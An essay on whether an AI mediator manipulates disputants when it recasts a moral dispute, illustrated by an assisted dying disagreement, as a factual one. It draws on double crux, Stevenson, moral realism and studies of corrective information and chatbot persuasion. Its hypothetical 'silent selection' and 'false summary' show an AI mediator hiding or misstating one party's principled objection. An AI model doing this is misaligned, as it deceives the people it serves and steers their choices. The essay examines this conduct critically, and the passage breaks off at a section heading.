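# When an AI mediator reframes moral disputes as empirical ones, is that manipulation?

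## What does a mediator do when it turns a moral dispute into a factual one?

In mediation, a third party helps people in a dispute talk to each other and look for a solution. Unlike a judge, the mediator cannot impose one. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, gives this as the usual legal definition. An AI mediator is an AI system that helps disagreeing parties understand each other or reach agreement, but has no authority to decide for them.

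A mediator can turn a moral dispute into a factual one by directing both sides to a factual question on which their conclusions seem to depend. Two people arguing over whether long prison sentences are just may find it easier to discuss whether long sentences reduce crime. This may show them what they really disagree about, but it may also leave a disagreement about values unspoken and unresolved while both of them think they have dealt with it. They might then complain that the mediator manipulated them, meaning, roughly, that its influence was wrongful because of how it worked on their beliefs, feelings or choices. Whether the complaint is fair depends a good deal on exactly what the mediator said.

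A factual, or empirical, disagreement is about what is, was or will be the case. This includes disagreements about causes and forecasts, even those that nobody can settle yet. A value disagreement is about what is good, right or more important, and it can persist when the parties agree on all the facts. For example, two patients may both accept that a drug would give them four more months of life and constant nausea, but one will take it while the other refuses.

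Mediators routinely rephrase what people say. OCDR's *Reframing to Resolve Conflict*, a guide from Minnesota's state office for dispute resolution, defines reframing as restating a person's words to make them less provocative and more productive, in particular by turning positions (what people say they want) into interests (the needs behind the demand). If a tenant calls the landlord a crook, the mediator might say that the tenant needs to know when the heating will work. Even this mild reframing risks removing a claim along with the insult, since "crook" also accuses the landlord of dishonesty. In factual reframing, the mediator goes further and presents a moral dispute as one that depends on a factual question.

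### Anna, Ben and the assisted dying bill

Anna and Ben are imaginary, but Parliament has been debating the same question. In June 2025 the House of Commons voted by 314 to 291 for a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales get help to end their lives. Members of the House of Lords then tabled over 1,200 amendments, and the bill ran out of time there, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. Lauren Edwards, a Labour MP, brought it back on 17 June 2026. *Assisted dying Bill reintroduced to Parliament* (2026), in The Pharmaceutical Journal, quotes the bill's official description, which makes the right to assistance "subject to safeguards and protections".

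Those safeguards are a large part of the public argument. *Parliament Act and assisted dying explained* (2026), a page by Humanists UK, which campaigns for the change, lists several. Doctors and panel members would check the patient for mental capacity and coercion at every meeting, and all would need training in domestic abuse, including financial abuse. Anyone who pressured another person into an assisted death would face life imprisonment.

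Anna supports the assisted dying bill because she thinks people who are dying should decide for themselves how it happens. Ben opposes it because he thinks ill and lonely people will feel they ought to choose death, and because he thinks a doctor should never help to end a life, whoever asks. An AI mediator then raises the question of whether the safeguards would prevent pressure on vulnerable people. It can raise this question in at least three ways.

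In the open offer, the mediator says, "You may disagree about what the safeguards would achieve, about whether a doctor should ever help someone die, or about both. Shall we begin with the safeguards?"

In the silent selection, the mediator asks, "Ben, how many patients do you think would come under pressure? Anna, what makes you confident that the panels would notice?" It continues with similar questions and never returns to what Ben said about doctors or says that it has left this out.

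The mediator says in the false summary, "So you both want to protect vulnerable people, and you differ only about whether these safeguards would do it."

The factual question is the same in all three cases, and it is fair because Ben raised the worry himself. The cases differ in what the mediator tells Anna and Ben about how much of their dispute the question covers. In the open offer, they know that their dispute may go beyond the question. In the silent selection, they have to notice this for themselves. In the false summary, the mediator falsely tells them both that Ben has no objection of principle, although he has stated one.

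### The double crux procedure

The most explicit method for finding the factual question inside a dispute is double crux, a five-step procedure from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien describes a crux as a belief that supports a conclusion, so that a person who gave up the belief might well give up the conclusion too. A double crux is a belief that the two parties disagree about, where either of them would change sides on the main question if they changed their mind about it.

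1. The parties find a disagreement. It can be a plain yes against a no, or a gap in confidence, as when one person thinks something 60% likely and the other 90%.
2. They make it concrete. They define their terms, pick specific cases, and talk about actions in preference to general beliefs. Anna and Ben would have to say what counts as pressure. A threat does, presumably, but what about a daughter who sighs over the care-home fees?
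3. They look for double cruxes. Each can list their own cruxes and compare lists, or they can think aloud together, in the form "it would take this or that to make me stop believing it".
4. They "resonate". Each spends some time imagining that the candidate crux is true, and then that it is false, and turns the result into an if-then sentence. Then they check whether they have any unspoken hesitation about that sentence.
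5. They repeat the process, since the first candidate often leads to a deeper one.

In Sabien's account, the parties succeed when they accept the same if-then statements, even if they don't end up on the same side. For example, two people who argue about school uniforms might agree that schools should have them if uniforms prevent bullying and should not if they don't. They can then look at the evidence on bullying.

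The definition doesn't exclude values, and Sabien writes that people's conclusions rest on "deeper assumptions or principles about what is right or good or true". But most of the benefits he describes come from having a factual question. For example, "Should schools have dress codes?" becomes "Do dress codes affect student focus?", a clearer question that research might answer. In the best case, the parties arrive at "some checkable fact or runnable experiment". Sabien calls the method preliminary and says nobody has yet studied it formally. Programmers have nevertheless built a chatbot based on it, the Double Crux Bot, which appeared in January 2024.

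The fourth step matters most for Anna and Ben. Ben would have to imagine a law under which no patient ever felt pushed, and ask himself whether he would then vote for it. If he would not, the effectiveness of the safeguards is not his crux, however much he has talked about it. Two people working through the procedure alone make this check themselves, but when a mediator picks the crux for them, the check happens only if the mediator asks for it. In the silent selection, the mediator stops after the third step. In the false summary, it gives Ben an if-then statement that he has already rejected (if the safeguards work, the law is acceptable).

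### Must people who disagree hold different beliefs?

Sabien gives a reason to expect that a disagreement has a crux. Suppose Alice wants more money for space exploration, Bob thinks that would be a decadent waste, and both are "moral and intelligent people who are capable of mature reasoning". Sabien argues that they must have different underlying beliefs, because otherwise they would already agree.

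Whether the argument is sound depends on what "beliefs" covers. If it covers principles and priorities as well as facts, the conclusion is close to a truism, because people who reason equally well from the same starting points will reach the same view, and those who disagree must have started from different points. That gives a mediator no reason to think the difference is factual. If "beliefs" means beliefs about facts, the conclusion is much more interesting, but it needs the further premise that moral and intelligent people share the same values and give them the same weight. Sabien does not defend that premise, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Anna and Ben might make identical forecasts about what the bill would do and still vote differently, without either of them being immoral or unintelligent.

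Sabien supports the argument with a rule of good faith, which is that people should assume others mean well unless there is clear evidence otherwise. He compares it to guessing the colour of marbles from a bag in which 70% are black, where the best guess is always black even though some guesses will be wrong. The rule is a good reason not to treat Ben as a fool or a villain, but it does not require anyone to think him misinformed. If he says that doctors must not help to end lives, and the mediator treats this as a mistaken forecast about safeguards, it is being polite to him but not taking him at his word.

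He also points readers to a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which shows that agents who meet certain conditions cannot hold different probabilities for the same event. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on what groups should do when their members judge the same plan differently, sets out the conditions. The agents must be perfectly rational and start with identical prior probabilities. They must also have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current probabilities, which means that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Real people seldom meet these conditions, and the paper notes that the assumption of identical priors is especially doubtful, so the theorem doesn't show that honest people must end up agreeing. A more basic limit in moral disputes is that the theorem covers only probabilities. If Anna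 and Ben met the conditions, they would agree on how likely a patient is to die under pressure, but they could still disagree about how bad that would be, or about whether anything could justify it.

One reader's comment on *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, an essay from the discussion forum LessWrong, shows that the method depends on a shared value. The reader divides the uniforms argument into three layers. The top layer is the disputed conclusion that uniforms are good. The middle layer is a factual claim, also disputed, that uniforms reduce embarrassment. The bottom layer is a value both parties hold, concern for the welfare of students. The factual claim can serve as the crux because both parties share the value beneath it. Anna and Ben share some values of this kind, since neither wants anyone bullied into dying. But Ben's objection to doctors helping anyone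 to die is equally basic, and Anna does not share it.

### Are there usually cruxes to find?

Critics of double crux doubt that the procedure will find much even when people share the same values. Most people's views on a contested question rest on many considerations, none of them decisive. Anna might support the bill because of what she thinks about choice, about pain, about how other countries have fared and about the way her mother died. If Ben refuted any one of these, she would probably still support it. If single cruxes are rare, double cruxes must be rarer still, because the belief that is decisive for Anna would also have to be decisive for Ben. The two may also agree that a consideration counts and in which direction, but disagree about how much. Anna can agree that pressure on patients is a serious drawback but give it less weight than Ben does.

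The critics also offer a simple check on whether a belief is a crux. If Ben could not hold his conclusion without the belief, he should be no more confident of the conclusion than of the belief. If he is 95% sure that Parliament should reject the bill but only 70% sure that the safeguards would fail, some of his confidence must come from elsewhere. The check still works if "giving up" a conclusion means only becoming unsure of it. If learning that the safeguards work would bring Ben down to even odds, he could now be at most 85% confident (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), which is still below 95%. A mediator could run the check by asking Ben how sure he is of the conclusion and how sure he is of the belief.

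CFAR's instructors replied, mainly from experience, that a single consideration lies behind a dispute more often than one would guess, particularly when the two people have similar goals and are deciding what to do. Often it is something that one side takes for granted and never mentions. In an example adapted from a real conversation, someone accepted all the evidence about the harm of global warming but was indifferent to cutting emissions, because they expected things to get so bad that only engineering the climate directly would help. The instructors also said that the method can still help when there is no single, shared crux. A person with twelve reasons can still say which would shift their view the most, and one party's crux is worth discussing even if the other party does not share it.

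That is a reasonable defence of looking for cruxes, but weaker evidence that they are common. CFAR collected feedback from 124 workshop participants who had practised the technique in pairs, usually for about twenty minutes, and 49% reported finding a double crux. The participants had chosen to attend, chosen their own topics, and judged their own success. Those who found a double crux rated the conversation 8.1 out of 10 on average, and those who didn't rated it 7.6, so most of the value they saw in the exercise did not depend on finding one. "Similar goals" is also a demanding condition. Two colleagues planning a project meet it, but a mediator would need to find out whether Anna and Ben do.

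In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the participants spent eight weeks looking for the questions that would shift their views the most and could be answered by 2030. The best shared crux, meaning a question that mattered to both sides, was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems had dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The questions that mattered most to one side were largely different from those that mattered most to the other.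 The 2030 deadline made the task harder, and Rosenberg and colleagues point out that any single question is unlikely to bring people who disagree this much a lot closer together. Still, a strong shared crux was hard to find even though the participants could summarise each other's arguments well and were arguing about a probability, which they could agree on without sharing any values.

People who look for a factual crux in a moral dispute may not find one. *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* reports that some pairs at practice sessions ran into moral intuitions "often untethered to anything empirical" and made little headway. A commenter, clone of saturn, predicted that people whose dispute hinges on values will be tempted to settle on a crux that looks relevant but has no connection to their real motives. Two parents who disagree about spanking might agree that it is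 wrong if it lowers children's earnings later in life and acceptable otherwise, though neither ever cared about earnings. Sabien replied that the commenter had mistaken the outcomes he could think of for the likely ones, and that a great many workshop graduates had found the technique useful. This disputes how often the problem occurs but doesn't show that it can't occur, and nobody in the exchange had data on it. Other participants said that discovering a difference in basic philosophy should count as a success, because the parties then know where they stand. This seems right, but it assumes that someone tells them. A mediator that wants an agreement by the end of the hour has a reason to accept the false crux, and the parties, who also want to finish, may be glad to be offered it.

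### A threshold test

How far the factual question can settle Anna and Ben's disagreement depends on how much pressure on patients each would tolerate. To illustrate with invented numbers, let q be the share of assisted deaths in which the patient acted under pressure, and let t be the highest q at which a person would support the law. Anna believes that q would be 0.5%, and her threshold is 2%, so she supports the law. Ben believes that q would be 5%. His threshold could also be 2%, or it could be 0.1%, or he may have no threshold because he would object even if q were zero.

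Now suppose that good evidence comes in and that both of them accept it.

| What the evidence shows | Ben's threshold is 2% | Ben's threshold is 0.1% | Ben has no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.05% | Both support the law | Both support the law | Anna supports, Ben opposes |
| q = 0.5% (Anna's estimate) | Both support the law | Anna supports, Ben opposes | Anna supports, Ben opposes |
| q = 5% (Ben's estimate) | Both oppose the law | Both oppose the law | Both oppose the law |

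If Anna and Ben have the same threshold, the facts will settle their dispute whichever way they turn out. "Pressure would affect no more than 2% of these deaths" is then a true double crux, because Anna believes it, Ben does not, and each would change sides if they changed their mind about it. Even the false summary would do little damage in this case, because it would be nearly true.

If Ben's threshold is 0.1%, any finding between 0.1% and 2% would settle the facts but leave him and Anna opposed on the law. Anna's own estimate is in that range, so Ben could accept her entire factual argument and consistently go on opposing the law. They also have no double crux by Sabien's definition. They disagree about whether q is at most 2%, but only Anna's position on the law depends on that. Ben's depends on whether q is at most 0.1%, and they both already think it is higher.

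Where do such thresholds come from? On one simple picture, a freely chosen assisted death does an amount of good b, and a death under pressure does an amount of harm h. The average value of an assisted death is then (1 − q)b − qh, which is zero or more as long as q is at most b/(b + h). A threshold of 2% means that a person considers a death under pressure 49 times as bad as a freely chosen one is good. For a threshold of 0.1% the figure is 999 times. Evidence about panels and training can change Ben's estimate of q. It cannot show that his 999 ought to have been 49. (How far evidence moves people's moral views in practice is a question for experiments, and people are less orderly than this formula.)

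In the last column, Ben either counts even a freely chosen assisted death as a harm, which makes b negative, or holds that doctors must not assist a death whatever the benefits and harms. No finding about q can change his mind, but a finding that q is above 2% can change Anna's. A discussion of the safeguards can therefore either bring Anna over to Ben's side or leave them both where they were. In the silent selection, nobody tells her that only her position is at stake. Who takes this risk doesn't depend on who supports the law. If Anna thought that dying people had a right to this help whatever happened to others, and Ben had a threshold, he would be the one taking the risk.

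The false summary hides the asymmetry from both of them. It says that they differ only about whether the safeguards work, which wrongly places Ben in the first column. Suppose the evidence then puts q at 0.5%. According to the summary, Ben should now support the law. If he refuses, he looks like someone who has lost an argument and won't admit it, although he said at the start that a doctor should never help to end a life. If he gives in, he does so because of a test he never accepted. Anna agreed to let the evidence decide, believing that Ben had agreed to the same thing.

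## How much moral disagreement rests on disagreement about facts?

If people who argue about a moral question usually had the same threshold, as Anna and Ben do in one column of the table, a mediator could safely treat most moral disputes as factual ones. Philosophers have disagreed since at least the 1940s about how many moral disputes are factual in this way. More recently, political scientists and psychologists have run relevant experiments. In many of them, researchers correct people's factual beliefs and then measure their opinions.

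### Belief and attitude

The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson gave the argument its usual terms in *Ethics and Language* (1944) and in a later essay, *The Nature of Ethical Disagreement*. Two people disagree in belief when one thinks something is true and the other thinks it isn't. They disagree in attitude when one favors something, the other opposes it, and at least one of them wants to change the other's attitude. Stevenson's example is a wage negotiation. The union favors higher pay and the company opposes it, so they disagree in attitude. They may also disagree in belief about how far the cost of living has risen or how much the company earns.

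Ethical arguments usually involve disagreement in both beliefs and attitudes, but attitudes matter more, for two reasons given in an Oxford University Press student summary of the essay. First, what people are for and against determines which facts are relevant. The company's earnings matter to the argument only because somebody wants a share of them. Second, attitudes determine when the argument is over. The dispute ends if the union drops its claim, even if the two sides still disagree about the cost of living, though it may continue even if they agree on every figure.

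Disagreement in attitude is broader than value disagreement. Anna is for the bill and Ben is against it, so they disagree in attitude whatever Ben's threshold is. They have a value disagreement only if they would still differ once they agreed on the facts. Stevenson thought that science could settle ethical disputes in general only if all disagreement in attitude came from disagreement in belief, and he saw no proof that it does. Two people might share all their beliefs, make no mistakes in reasoning, and still differ in attitude because of temperament, upbringing or social position. He declined to say how likely this was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he also counted an individual's uncertainty about a moral issue as a moral problem. More facts may or may not help someone who is torn about the bill.

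Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, have a reason to hope that Stevenson's possibility is rare. If there are moral truths to discover, we would expect competent people to agree about them more than they do, so realists need to explain why they don't. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd suggested that agreement on the nonmoral facts would remove almost all everyday moral disagreement. In the same decade, David Brink argued more cautiously that most moral disputes could be resolved in principle, and that they persisted because of self-interest and poor reasoning as well as ignorance of the facts. He also allowed that some moral questions have no single right answer.

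Only part of this explanation would help a mediator. A landlord who opposes rent control because it would cost him money might agree with his tenants if he were impartial, but a better study of rent control won't make him impartial. The realists were also describing what people would think if they had all the facts and reasoned well. Even if they were right, we could infer little about what Anna and Ben will think after an hour with a chatbot.

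### The search for disagreement that survives the facts

A direct test of the realists' hope would require two groups who agree on all the relevant facts, reason equally well, have no personal stake, and still judge the same act differently. Richard Brandt, a philosopher who did fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona, thought he had found such a case. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954) he reported that Hopi children caught birds, tied strings to them and played with them so roughly that they seldom lived long. Hopi adults did not object, though many other Americans would have. Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference, such as a belief that birds felt no pain or that animals were rewarded after death. He found none, and was inclined to conclude that the two groups differed in their basic attitude to animal suffering.

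The weak point is Brandt's search for a factual belief that would explain the disagreement, because he could rule out only the beliefs he thought to ask about. Michele Moody-Adams argued in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that before calling a disagreement between two cultures basic, one would have to know that they attach the same meaning to the act, which an outsider can hardly ever establish. People can also tolerate something without judging it to be right. Many who would object to the children's games, for example, have never asked how the chickens they eat were raised.

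John Doris and Alexandra Plakias looked for better evidence in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008). They used research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on the "culture of honour" in the American South, where, on their account, men expect one another to answer an insult with force. In one laboratory experiment, an accomplice of the researchers bumped into male students and swore at them. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79% in the insulted southerners and 33% in the insulted northerners. In a field experiment, employers around the country received a letter from an invented job applicant who admitted to killing a man who had had an affair with his fiancée and taunted him about it in a bar. Employers in the South and West sent more sympathetic replies than those in the North, but this difference did not appear when the applicant had stolen cars instead. Doris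 and Plakias argued that factual error, self-interest and irrationality do not explain the pattern well. The employers had nothing to gain from sympathising with a stranger, and they had all read the same account of the killing.

But Nisbett and Cohen's explanation of the culture suggests a factual difference. They traced it to herding communities with weak law enforcement, where a man who let an insult pass risked having his animals stolen. If southerners still believe that an unanswered insult leads to worse trouble, they disagree with northerners about consequences. People can also sympathize with a killer and still think he did wrong. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser raised doubts about these data in 2010 and proposed a different case, a rural Mayan population that, in one study, did not treat harm by action as morally different from harm by omission. This may be a better example, because it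 is hard to think of a factual mistake that would produce this view.

None of these cases clearly separates moral disagreement from factual disagreement, and perhaps none could, because the two sides might always differ on some factual belief that nobody checked. The realists also cannot point to a large moral dispute that ended solely because both sides came to agree on all the facts. But researchers can change one factual belief at a time and see whether people's moral or political opinions change too.

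### What happens when people learn the facts

Immigration suits such experiments because people often get the numbers badly wrong. John Sides, writing for the political science site Good Authority, cites a study in which Americans put the foreign-born share of the population at 28% when it was actually 12%. People who overestimate the number of immigrants also tend to view immigration less favourably, so a mediator might well conclude that correcting the number would change their views.

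In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016) used four survey experiments from 2006 to 2010 to test whether learning the true size of the foreign-born population changes people's views on immigration. Some respondents only guessed the size, some guessed and then read the correct figure, some read the figure without guessing, and some did neither. All then said whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, on a scale from 1 (increase a lot) to 5 (decrease a lot).

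| Experiment | Comparison | Change on the five-point scale (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Corrected after guessing, against only guessing | +0.24 (0.12) |
| 2008 | Read the figure, against only guessing | −0.29 (0.14) |
| 2010, Knowledge Networks | Read the figure, against only guessing | +0.23 (0.11) |
| 2010, YouGov | Read the figure, against only guessing | +0.04 (0.10) |

A plus sign means that people became more restrictive, so in two of the experiments the true, lower figure seems to have made them less welcoming. Some of these changes are not tiny compared with the 0.58 gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats in the 2010 Knowledge Networks survey. But the changes point in opposite directions, as one would expect if the true effect were near zero. The correction also had no greater effect on people whose guesses had been furthest off. By the time Hopkins and colleagues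 published the work in 2019, they had run seven experiments over 11 years with the same overall result: the information lowered people's estimates of the foreign-born population but didn't change their attitudes.

Gilens (2001), by contrast, found in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* that knowing certain facts significantly influenced people's political judgements. He used ordinary surveys and randomised experiments to test facts such as whether the crime rate was rising or falling and how much of the federal budget went on foreign aid. He concluded that many Americans would hold different views if they knew these facts.

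The two findings may be compatible because the facts play different roles in people's reasons. Someone who thinks that foreign aid should take 5% of the budget and believes that it takes 20% will want to cut it. If they learn that it takes about 1%, they have a reason to want more, even if their values stay the same. This is the threshold test again, with a threshold that the person already had. Few people seem to have a target number of immigrants in mind. If they worry about jobs or the American way of life, learning the correct number doesn't address that worry. So Hopkins and colleagues' result shows that the number of immigrants is rarely a crux, but some other fact about immigration might be.

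*Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* (Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave, 2026) tested a fact that looks closer to people's reasons. The researchers gave Americans correct information about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, and again attitudes barely changed. Their explanation, for which they claim only suggestive evidence, is that people shifted their view of what an acceptable immigrant is like. Someone who had complained that too many immigrants claim welfare could accept the lower figure and decide that it was still too high. If Ben did this, he would accept that pressure affects 0.5% of assisted deaths and lower his threshold from 2% to 0.1%. The threshold test assumes that thresholds stay fixed as evidence comes in, and in this study they may not have. A more innocent reading is that many people have never chosen a threshold, and a real figure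 may be the first thing that makes them think about one.

*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), by contrast, describes a growing literature in which people usually revise their political views in the direction of the evidence. It cites a 2025 experiment in which Stagnaro and Amsalem found that learning facts about gun control could bring people's attitudes closer together. Conversations with AI can also change opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed politics with a chatbot for nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, moved their opinions 2.94 percentage points further than a written message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

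That experiment measured persuasion as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from facts. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots reduced people's belief in a conspiracy when they supplied factual evidence against it, but not when they had to persuade without any. But whether a conspiracy took place is itself a factual question, so someone who stops believing in it has nothing further to decide. Ben, once he accepts the evidence about safeguards, still has to decide what it means for the bill. The immigration experiments suggest that people often accept the evidence without going on to decide what it means for policy.

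### When the value comes first

People can get a number wrong in a way that fits their opinion even if the opinion doesn't depend on the number. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the attitude may cause the misperception. People who already dislike immigration may give a high figure because it seems to match how they feel.

The psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto have studied this reversal. In one survey, they asked about the death penalty, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, the 1,567 participants were all visitors to a website about moral psychology. Participants first rated how right or wrong each practice was, regardless of its consequences. Then they answered factual questions, such as whether the death penalty deters crime and how often courts convict innocent people.

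On all four issues, the more immoral people thought a practice was in itself, the fewer benefits and the more drawbacks they expected from it. In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto report the same pattern for global warming, vegetarianism, same-sex marriage and several other subjects. It even appears in the footbridge dilemma, an invented case in which the only way to save several people from a runaway trolley is to push a large man into its path. People who thought pushing him was wrong also thought that his body was less likely to stop the trolley and that he would suffer more. Very few participants said that a practice was wrong but useful, or that it was right but had many drawbacks. The link between moral and factual judgements was stronger in people with more moral conviction, meaning a sense that their attitude rests on fundamental beliefs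 about right and wrong. This last finding is from the abstract of the original 2013 paper, as reproduced in The Incidental Economist's *Making the world fit your world-view*.

A survey like this can't show whether moral views shape factual beliefs or the reverse. People might think the death penalty is wrong because they believe it kills innocent people and deters nobody. They might also have found it hard to set consequences aside when the questionnaire told them to, and answering the moral questions first may have encouraged them to keep their later answers consistent. So Liu and Ditto ran an experiment in which participants read an essay arguing that the death penalty was either inherently moral or inherently immoral. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other consequence. The essays changed participants' factual beliefs as well as their moral views. Readers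 of the essay against the death penalty came to think it less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill the innocent.

In *Motivated Political Reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck also found that moral values influence factual beliefs, using a preregistered online experiment on a representative sample of 1,500 Americans. The effect depended on people's political leanings and widened the gap between the two sides. Participants did not distort their beliefs when given a financial reason to. The researchers infer that deep values are a stronger motive than money, or at least than the sums offered.

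Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, call part of the process "factualization", the building of justifications that look descriptive for what is really a moral evaluation. This also complicates the realists' account. Defenders of slavery held many false beliefs about the people they enslaved. Those factual errors may have produced the moral one, but it seems at least as likely that people who profited from slavery held the beliefs because they were convenient.

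A mediator will find factual disagreement in almost any moral dispute, whatever caused the dispute. Suppose Ben says that 5% of assisted deaths would happen under pressure and Anna says 0.5%. They may disagree about the bill because their estimates differ. Or Ben may have started from the conviction that doctors must never help to end a life, and a high estimate may seem right to him because it fits that conviction. The mediator hears the same estimates and conclusions in both cases, so a factual disagreement that appears to explain a moral one may instead be a result of it.

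Asking Ben directly is of limited help. Following the double crux procedure, he can imagine a law under which nobody feels pushed and honestly report that he would support it. But if his estimate came from his principle, he may find out only when the evidence arrives and he discovers another reason to object. That wouldn't make him dishonest or his estimate wrong. Liu and colleagues also stress that moral views and beliefs about facts can influence each other. The mediator can't tell the direction of influence from what the parties believe.

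### A dispute about forecasts that stayed open

A disagreement can also be mainly factual and still persist. For example, in its project on AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for shared cruxes and found only weak ones, even though the main question was how likely a catastrophe is, not how bad it would be. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, is the project's full report.

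The sceptical group consisted of nine "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, and two specialists. The concerned group consisted of 11 specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the sceptics' median forecast of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The discussion explains only part of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

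The participants had time, knew the subject and understood each other's arguments, so the report does not attribute their disagreement to haste, ignorance or misunderstanding. Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100, with the sceptics putting the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But they differed a great deal on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 in the concerned group. This difference reflected more general habits of thought. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others.

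The arithmetic of cruxes also explains some of the stalemate, because an event that would change a forecast a lot may be unlikely to happen. In an illustration from the report, a concerned participant starts at 25% and identifies an event that would lower this to 6.2%. The participant thinks the event has only a 20% chance of happening, and if it doesn't happen, the forecast rises to 29.7%, since the weighted average must equal the starting point (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). So the participant will most likely see the result they expected, which moves their forecast by less than five points.

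An earlier, larger tournament had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments for four months, but neither group materially changed the other's views. Scientists who run joint experiments with their opponents are somewhat more likely to change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those surveyed reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported that nobody had, and about 41% said it was complicated. Their experiments gave them new data, which people arguing about the year 2100 don't have.

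Still, a factual disagreement need not block a decision. Several sceptics thought their own forecasts were worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same policy as a 25% chance. If both forecasts are above both people's thresholds for acting, the two people can agree on what to do without deciding whose forecast is right. A mediator that insisted on settling the facts first would miss this possible agreement.

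### Which disputes turn on facts?

Nobody has counted how many moral disputes would end if the parties agreed on the facts. The closest evidence comes from three debates about AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to sort the premises in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. Speakers who disagreed about extinction or jobs differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. Values and definitions played a much larger part in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, cited measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements, but he doubted that relief from an artificial partner was the good they were supposed to measure. Their exchange is an everyday example of the possibility Stevenson raised, that people can agree on the facts and still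 disagree morally.

Even the debate about jobs combined factual and moral disagreement. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI would eliminate jobs. Evidence might settle two of their disagreements: whether the gains would go to a few people and whether the labour market would recover by itself. It wouldn't settle the third, which was whether the change was worth the instability.

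In the study, speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual ones. The exact figures may not carry over to other disputes, because the models had to infer the unstated premises and podcast guests talking about technology are not typical disputants. But the direction makes sense, since people rarely state a value that seems obvious to them. A dispute will therefore look more factual than it is to a mediator working from a transcript.

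The evidence suggests that most moral disputes involve disagreement about facts, but few are entirely factual. A dispute is most likely to be entirely factual when people want the same outcome and disagree about how to achieve it, or when they are arguing about how much of something to have and already know roughly how much they want. Disputes about forecasts can also be entirely factual, though the parties may have to wait decades for the answer. This is least likely when one side objects to an act in itself. Miske (2019), in a thesis on attitudes to the death penalty, notes that statistics may be irrelevant to people who support executions purely as retribution. Evidence about deterrence doesn't address their reason for supporting executions.

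The dispute over assisted dying is partly about means and partly about the act itself. Anna and Ben both want panels to notice a coercive relative, and whether panels would do so is a factual question about means. Whether a doctor may help someone die at all is a question about the act. A mediator that raises the safeguards is therefore right that there are facts to discuss, but it has no good grounds for telling Ben that he and Anna disagree only about those facts.

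## Can the facts in a moral dispute be separated from the values?

Whether the panels would notice a coercive relative looks like a question of fact, but it may also involve values, because someone who calls a relative coercive usually means to condemn him as well as to describe what he did. If the word carries a moral judgement, Anna and Ben may be disagreeing about values even while they discuss the safeguards, and a mediator could not keep values out of the conversation just by asking about coercion.

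### Words that describe and evaluate

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage "thick", now the usual term, because they both describe and evaluate. He said they are "guided by the world", since whether an act is brutal depends on what happened, and also "action-guiding", since a brutal act usually gives somebody a reason to do something about it. Thin concepts such as good, wrong and ought evaluate while describing very little. A parent who hears that a teacher is cruel, rather than just bad, learns that somebody disapproves of him and also what to ask her child about.

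The line between thin moral concepts, such as "good", and thick ones, such as "cruel", is not sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that moral realists think facts about the world also guide how we use thin concepts, because in their view some acts really are wrong. Samuel Scheffler noted that fairness, autonomy and consent are hard to classify, since they describe more than "good" does and less than "cruel". Arguments about assisted dying are full of such words. Both supporters, who speak of dying with dignity, and opponents, who speak of the dignity of every human life, use "dignity" as praise.

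### Can a thick term be taken apart?

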